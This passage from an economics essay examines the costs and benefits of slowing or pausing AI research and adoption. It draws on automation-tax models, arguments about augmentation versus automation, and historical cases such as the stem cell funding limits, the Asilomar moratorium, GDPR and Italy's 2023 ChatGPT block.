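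*New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium*, a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that demand for graduates is highest when technologies are new and falls steadily as they mature. A pause could therefore reduce graduates' pay advantage by letting existing AI mature, but it could also delay the new kinds of work that later technologies create.

### When automation runs too fast

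A clerk who loses her job to AI may need years to retrain, and banks rarely lend against wages she might earn later. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, show that automation can happen too fast for this reason, even if it eventually raises output and the government does not care about inequality.

Suppose slightly faster automation cuts the clerk's income by $10,000 this year but raises it by $12,500 in five years, after she has moved to an occupation that automation has made more productive. Everyone else combined gets $10,000 more this year and $12,500 less in five years. People who can save and borrow at 4% value $12,500 in five years at about $10,300 today. The clerk cannot borrow and badly needs money now. If she discounts the future at 12%, the $12,500 is worth only about $7,100 to her today.

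Slowing automation slightly would therefore benefit her by about $2,900 and everyone else by about $300. In effect, everyone else lends her money at about 4.6%, a loan no bank would make. Firms don't take these gains into account, because each compares its own costs and profits at the market interest rate.

Beraja and Zorzi fit a fuller model to American wages by occupation since 1980. In it, the best policy slows automation, raising its half-life (roughly the time until half of it is complete) from 16 years to 22. The policy's tax on automation starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to about zero by year 25. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% of their consumption. Other workers lose 0.19% and new generations 0.08%, and the overall gain is 0.20%. An earlier draft (Beraja and Zorzi 2022) put the overall gain at 4%, so the size of the gain is much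 less certain than its direction.

The evidence on young workers fits this model only partly. Beraja and Zorzi study people who already have an occupation and lose income when firms automate it, but in the payroll data experienced workers keep their jobs while young people are not hired. Like the workers in the model, a graduate with debts and the wrong degree has trouble borrowing and retraining. But many future graduates can still choose another subject, and in the model people who enter the labour market later lose from the tax.

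### Slower adoption, slower research or income support

Beraja and Zorzi's tax applies to firms' investment in automation, so their argument supports slowing adoption. It supports slowing research only indirectly, since a frontier pause would leave firms free to automate with existing models while delaying new ones that might help workers. The tax is also temporary and could be limited to the occupations under pressure.

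Some governments already influence the pace of automation. Beraja and Zorzi note that South Korea cut its tax credits for automation and that Nevada taxed autonomous vehicles. They also cite work by Acemoglu and colleagues showing that American taxes favour automation. Suppose an employer pays $100 for a worker's time, of which the worker takes home $75, and could instead buy a machine for $95, including $5 of tax. Automating saves the employer $5, but if the worker then stays unemployed, society has used $90 of real resources to replace work that the worker would have done for $75. Removing this tax bias would slow only the automation that saves employers the least.

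Income support would address the borrowing problem more directly. If the government could lend or pay displaced workers enough, Beraja and Zorzi's efficiency reason for slowing automation would disappear. They estimate that payments of about $20,000 per automated worker would help those workers as much as the tax does. For ten million workers, that comes to $200 billion, most of which would be a transfer between people. In the earlier example, a one-year pause that set users back by three months would cost about $600 billion in lost output.

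On these figures, support is a much cheaper answer to job losses than a research pause. But it would cost far more than the United States now budgets for similar help for workers displaced by trade, and raising the money would do some economic damage. Officials would also have to identify the people AI had harmed. This would be harder for graduates who were never hired than for dismissed clerks, because the graduates would have no dismissal letter to show and no proof that AI was the reason.

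### Steering research towards tools that help workers

Some economists want to change what AI researchers try to build instead of how fast they work. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, argues that technologists, executives and policymakers have too much incentive to automate work and too little to augment it by helping people do more. He names the trap after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person. Machines that imitate people can replace them, and the machines' owners then gain wealth and power while workers lose bargaining strength. He wants researchers to judge AI by what people and machines can achieve together that neither people nor older tools could. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson also want the field to change its aims.

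The payroll data support part of this argument. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use Anthropic's records of Claude use to separate occupations in which AI mostly does the task from those in which it mostly assists. Among workers aged 22 to 25, one standard deviation more automating use is associated with employment growth about 10 points lower. Assisting use has no clear link to employment in that age group and a small positive link among workers over 40.

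Goldfarb replies that "one worker's automation is another's augmentation." In *The Turing Transformation*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) argue that a technology's effect on inequality depends on whose tasks it automates, not on whether it automates tasks. Satellite navigation automated a skill that London taxi drivers spend years learning, which let many people without that skill drive for a living. An AI system that automated diagnosis could likewise reduce doctors' pay advantage while giving nurses more responsible, better-paid work.

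Tools that augment the best-paid workers can widen the pay gap, which is a strong objection to using augmentation as a guide to equality. The objection is weaker if AI takes over whole jobs, because there may be nobody left in the occupation to augment. The payroll data also suggest that the workers hurt so far are beginners, who are seldom well paid.

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) models two competing research paths whose harms are uncertain. The best policy depends on how large the possible harm is relative to the benefit. Gans finds that it can even make sense to concentrate research on the more harmful path, contrary to the usual intuition that society should diversify its research. Making developers liable for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them beforehand. However, liability is harder to apply to job losses than to harms such as a faulty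 diagnosis, over which a patient can sue. Workers generally have no legal claim against the maker of a better tool, and a court could hardly determine which model had kept a graduate from getting an interview.

### Can a general purpose technology be steered?

Brynjolfsson's proposal is harder to apply to frontier research than to a single product, because the industries that apply the research find most of its uses later. Engineers developed the graphics chips behind today's AI largely for video games. A government trying in 2000 to steer chip research towards good jobs would have had little idea what to encourage.

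Anthropic's data on Claude present the same difficulty because they cover broadly capable models, which one customer may use to replace junior staff and another to help them. The evidence linking automating uses to fewer jobs is therefore mostly about what customers do with AI. It does not show that laboratories could have prevented the losses by training different models.

Governments have more influence over how AI is used. They could stop taxing labour more heavily than machines, subsidise firms that redesign entry-level jobs around AI, or buy tools that help staff in public hospitals and schools do more. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, point out that market incentives also determine a technology's direction, and that overly strict rules reduce experimentation. A subsidy would leave firms free to try other uses, but officials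 would still have to guess which redesigned jobs will last.

Laboratories directly control some general features of a model, including how long it can work without supervision, because they decide how much to train it on long, independent tasks. The ability to work unsupervised also worries safety researchers, because agents that act alone can do more damage. In the *Knowledge Economy* model, limiting this ability would favour less knowledgeable workers but reduce output. The limit would be only partial, since a customer can write software that feeds a model one short task after another without supervision.

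## What past restrictions did to research and adoption

A restriction on AI could keep affecting research and adoption after a government lifts it, because the producers and users of a general purpose technology build on each other's inventions. The inventions that a restriction prevents may come late or never.

In the worked example of one laboratory, hospitals and law firms, a temporary restriction has almost no lasting effect. Holding the model's improvement at 0 cuts each sector's co-invention from 1/3 to 1/4. Once the limit ends, the laboratory responds to the lower co-invention by choosing an improvement of 0.31. The sectors then choose 0.33, and both sides soon return to 1/3.

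Fixed costs can make the damage permanent. Suppose a laboratory spends 100 a year on a medical version of its model, and ten hospitals each pay 12 a year for it. During a pause, three hospitals that were counting on a better model cancel their projects. The other seven pay only 84 in total, so the laboratory drops the medical version and they have to cancel too. After the pause, no hospital will start a project without a medical version, and the laboratory won't build one until at least nine hospitals sign up.

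### Early rules and later inventions

Goldfarb argues that early regulation and enforcement have an outsized effect on the speed and direction of innovation in a general purpose technology, because they affect the feedback between its producers and its users. One of his cases is online fraud. The internet grew out of research networks, and its basic protocols had no way to check whether a stranger was honest. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, brought its first case against an online fraudster in September 1994 and its hundredth in September 1999. In Goldfarb's account, enforcement helped online shopping to grow, and that growth created demand for better verification, which companies met with new browsers, other software and changes to credit card policies. Enforcement over customer ratings came later, when verification systems were already well developed.

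Goldfarb's other case is privacy. The United States passed a law to protect children online, but for everyone else it relied on companies to regulate themselves and keep the promises in their contracts. Other countries' regulators chose differently, and he thinks these choices also affected what companies invented.

He does not claim to know whether early rules speed up or slow down innovation. Economists can say that such rules will have an "impact" on AI, but they have little evidence on how a rule for producers changes what users invent, or vice versa. The fraud case suggests that enforcement can help a technology spread, but online shopping might have grown nearly as fast without those hundred cases. *Economic Policy for Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) singles out rules on privacy, trade and liability as especially likely to influence how AI spreads. Researchers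 have since measured the effects of two privacy decisions, though the best evidence on restricting research itself comes from biology.

### Stem cells without federal money

Scientists first isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any kind of tissue, in 1998. Because isolating the cells destroys embryos, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for the research in August 2001. Researchers could use federal money to study existing cell lines but not to create or study new ones. They could still use private or state money for any of this work. The policy lasted until March 2009.

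Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated the policy's effect from citations. They took 16 important early papers on stem cells and counted how many later papers by American and foreign scientists cited them each year. They did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that scientists also discovered in 1998 and that the policy did not restrict. If American work fell behind foreign work on stem cells but not on RNA interference, the policy was the likely reason.

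In 2001, American stem cell research was 51% below the level this comparison predicted. It was 59% below in 2002–03 and 29% below in 2004–07, and by 2007 the gap was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The policy came only in August 2001 and papers take six months to a year to appear, so many scientists had probably held back since the 2000 presidential election, when it was unclear what the new government would allow. Furman and colleagues cannot separate the effect of this uncertainty from that of the policy, so part of the early loss may have come from the threat of a restriction.

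These percentages compare American scientists with foreign ones, and some of the gap may reflect foreign gains. Suppose each group would have written 100 papers. If the Americans write 70 and the foreigners respond by writing 120, American output falls 42% relative to foreign output, although the Americans write only 30% fewer papers and world output falls only 5%. Something like this may have happened. *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) cites interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people described American reluctance as their chance to make a mark in the field.

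American scientists also found ways around the limits. Output at the top 25 universities fell by about 33% on average, compared with 46% at other American institutions, and almost fully recovered after 2003. Harvard opened a stem cell institute in 2004, raised about $50 million from donors within two years, and kept the work physically separate from its federally funded laboratories. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind only in 2001. State governments helped later, starting with New Jersey's first research grants in December 2005.

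Vakili and colleagues conclude that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published up to 2010 and compared their authors' locations with those for papers on other stem cells and RNA interference.

| Where authors worked | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
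| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with flexible rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries with tight rules | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Only 42 of the papers appeared in the first five years after the 1998 discovery, so even a serious early shortfall hardly changes a total that runs to 2010. Vakili and colleagues also find an early lag. In both accounts, American research recovered while the policy was still in force. The case is therefore evidence of how scientists work around a restriction, but not of how quickly a field recovers after a real halt ends.

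Like a frontier pause, the stem cell policy allowed work on what already existed but discouraged the creation of anything new. The old cell lines were a poor substitute for new ones because mouse cells had contaminated most of them. But the policy restricted only federal funding, and private investors pay for most frontier AI research, so a similar limit on grants would barely affect the leading laboratories. A legal halt would also block work funded by private and state money, which kept stem cell research going. Laboratories could then avoid the halt mainly by moving work abroad, and data centres are harder to move than cell cultures.

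The countries with tight rules are a closer comparison, because they typically banned research on embryonic stem cells while allowing other stem cell research. Their share of the embryonic research was less than half their share of the other two fields. Scientists in Germany wrote 8% of the papers on other stem cells but 4% of those on embryonic cells. Laws probably explain much of this gap, though countries that banned the research may also have had fewer scientists who wanted to do it. Research continued worldwide because most countries with active scientists allowed it.

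### Halts that scientists chose for safety

The moratorium on recombinant DNA research looks more like what some AI researchers propose. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared the experiments could create dangerous microbes. Researchers generally complied. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safety rules for more dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued formal guidelines in 1976.

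The field does not seem to have suffered lasting damage. Genentech, an early biotechnology company, began in 1976, its scientists and their partners made human insulin in bacteria two years later, and American regulators approved the drug in 1982. But the harm from the delay is hard to measure. Scientists in many countries stopped at the same time, which leaves no unaffected group to compare them with, and nobody knows how much sooner the drug would have arrived without the delay.

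The moratorium restricted research directly, so in form it is the closest of these cases to a halt in training frontier models, but the circumstances were much easier. It lasted about seven months, covered only some experiments, and mostly stopped academics, who did not have billions of dollars of equipment standing idle. They also had a specific question to answer, how to contain the microbes. A pause in AI research would be more likely to end as well as this one did if laboratories agreed beforehand on what they needed to find out.

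In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked scientists who already had grants to stop voluntarily. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and began reviewing risky proposals one by one. Researchers could try to estimate the pause's effect with the method used to study stem cell restrictions, comparing citations to the affected virus papers with citations to similar work on other viruses. But so few laboratories did these experiments that the estimate would be imprecise, and it would be difficult to tell whether work had moved abroad or ended.

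This pause also worked through public funding, so it is a weak guide to a halt in private AI research. Its purpose was closer to that of an AI pause, because the fear was that a laboratory accident would harm outsiders. Citation counts would measure the research lost to such a policy but not its main benefit, the prevention of an accident, so even a successful pause would appear harmful.

The AI laboratories' own pauses in 2026 are the most direct examples, but their costs are hard to estimate from outside. An economist would need to know what each company had planned to train and how much of the lost time it later recovered. The pauses were also too short to show any lasting effect.

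### Europe's privacy law and the missing apps

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It gives people more control over their personal data and requires companies to protect it. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new launches fell by 47.2%.

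The loss of new apps matters more than the disappearance of old ones. Developers know what their existing apps earn, so the apps that leave should mostly be those that earn too little to justify the cost of complying. Nobody knows in advance whether a new app will succeed. If one launch in a thousand becomes a hit and developers cannot tell which, halving the launches halves the hits. The data roughly fit this pattern, since the number of apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the number of launches. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the law would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps beyond what they pay by 32%. This figure leaves out the value of better privacy. Apps did become less intrusive after the law, although part of that change continued an earlier trend.

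Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that the study by Janßen and colleagues has no control group and probably overestimates how many apps the law drove out. Comparing the Play Store before and after May 2018 would count apps that left for other reasons as losses caused by the law. Janßen and colleagues acknowledge that unaffected apps are hard to find, because the law covers any company that handles Europeans' data, wherever it is based. They also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey is decent evidence that the law had some effect, but it can't confirm its size, and it reached only developers who had stayed in business.

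The GDPR restricts the use of data and is still in force, so it is evidence about lasting rules, not temporary ones. It also fell on app developers, whose work is a form of co-invention based on the smartphone. The app results are therefore weaker evidence about a frontier pause than about rules that impose the same compliance costs on every small company with an AI product. Such rules could eliminate many projects whose value nobody could have predicted, and the loss might matter little to existing customers at first.

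### Italy without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in Italy after the country's data protection authority objected to how it handled personal data. Access returned on 28 April. The closure was unexpected and affected only one country, which makes it useful for measuring what ChatGPT was worth to its users.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared software developers in Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain, using public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Their data cover more than 36,000 people over the four working days before Italy blocked ChatGPT and the four after. They found no significant change in the developers' overall output, although Italians became less likely to resolve reported problems in their code. Less experienced Italian users were about 10% more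 likely to produce something on the first two working days after the block, and project owners accepted more of their changes. ChatGPT may have been giving beginners wrong answers they could not recognise, or it may have distracted them.

An earlier version of the research suggested that the block did much more harm. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used a smaller sample and reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% for two working days and then recovered. It measured output by software releases, which are rare on any given day. The 2024 paper replaces this one, so the 50% figure is outdated as an estimate of the block's effect.

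Neither result is strong evidence about the effects of losing AI altogether, because developers in Italy could still use GitHub Copilot, and searches for virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, jumped after the block. The study also covers only the models of early 2023, which made far more programming mistakes than today's. A similar block now would probably hurt developers more.

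Financial analysts seem to have lost more than programmers. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who followed the same companies. During the block, the analysts in Italy used less AI and issued fewer earnings forecasts, and forecasts became less accurate. The gap between buying and selling prices for shares also widened, a sign that investors had less reliable information. Comparing analysts of the same company is a strong design because any news about the company should reach both groups.

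The evidence for a lasting effect comes from share prices. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, an earlier working paper by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), found that Italian companies whose work was most exposed to generative AI lost about 9% of their value relative to less exposed ones while the block lasted. Smaller and newer companies lost more. Exposed companies had not noticeably recovered two months after ChatGPT returned.

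The block itself can hardly have cost the companies 9% of their value. If a company is worth 20 years of profits, losing a month's profit would lower its value by about 0.4%. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors may have remained worried about future privacy rules. The estimate could also be wrong, since share prices move for many reasons and the Italian market as a whole did not change significantly. The abstract of the published 2025 paper no longer mentions the 9% loss.

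Italy blocked access to an existing product, which a frontier pause would not do, so the direct costs of the block are a poor estimate of what a pause would cost. The possible effect on investment is more relevant, because companies might put off investing in AI if they expected one pause to lead to others. A government could reduce that risk by announcing in advance how long a pause would last and what would end it.
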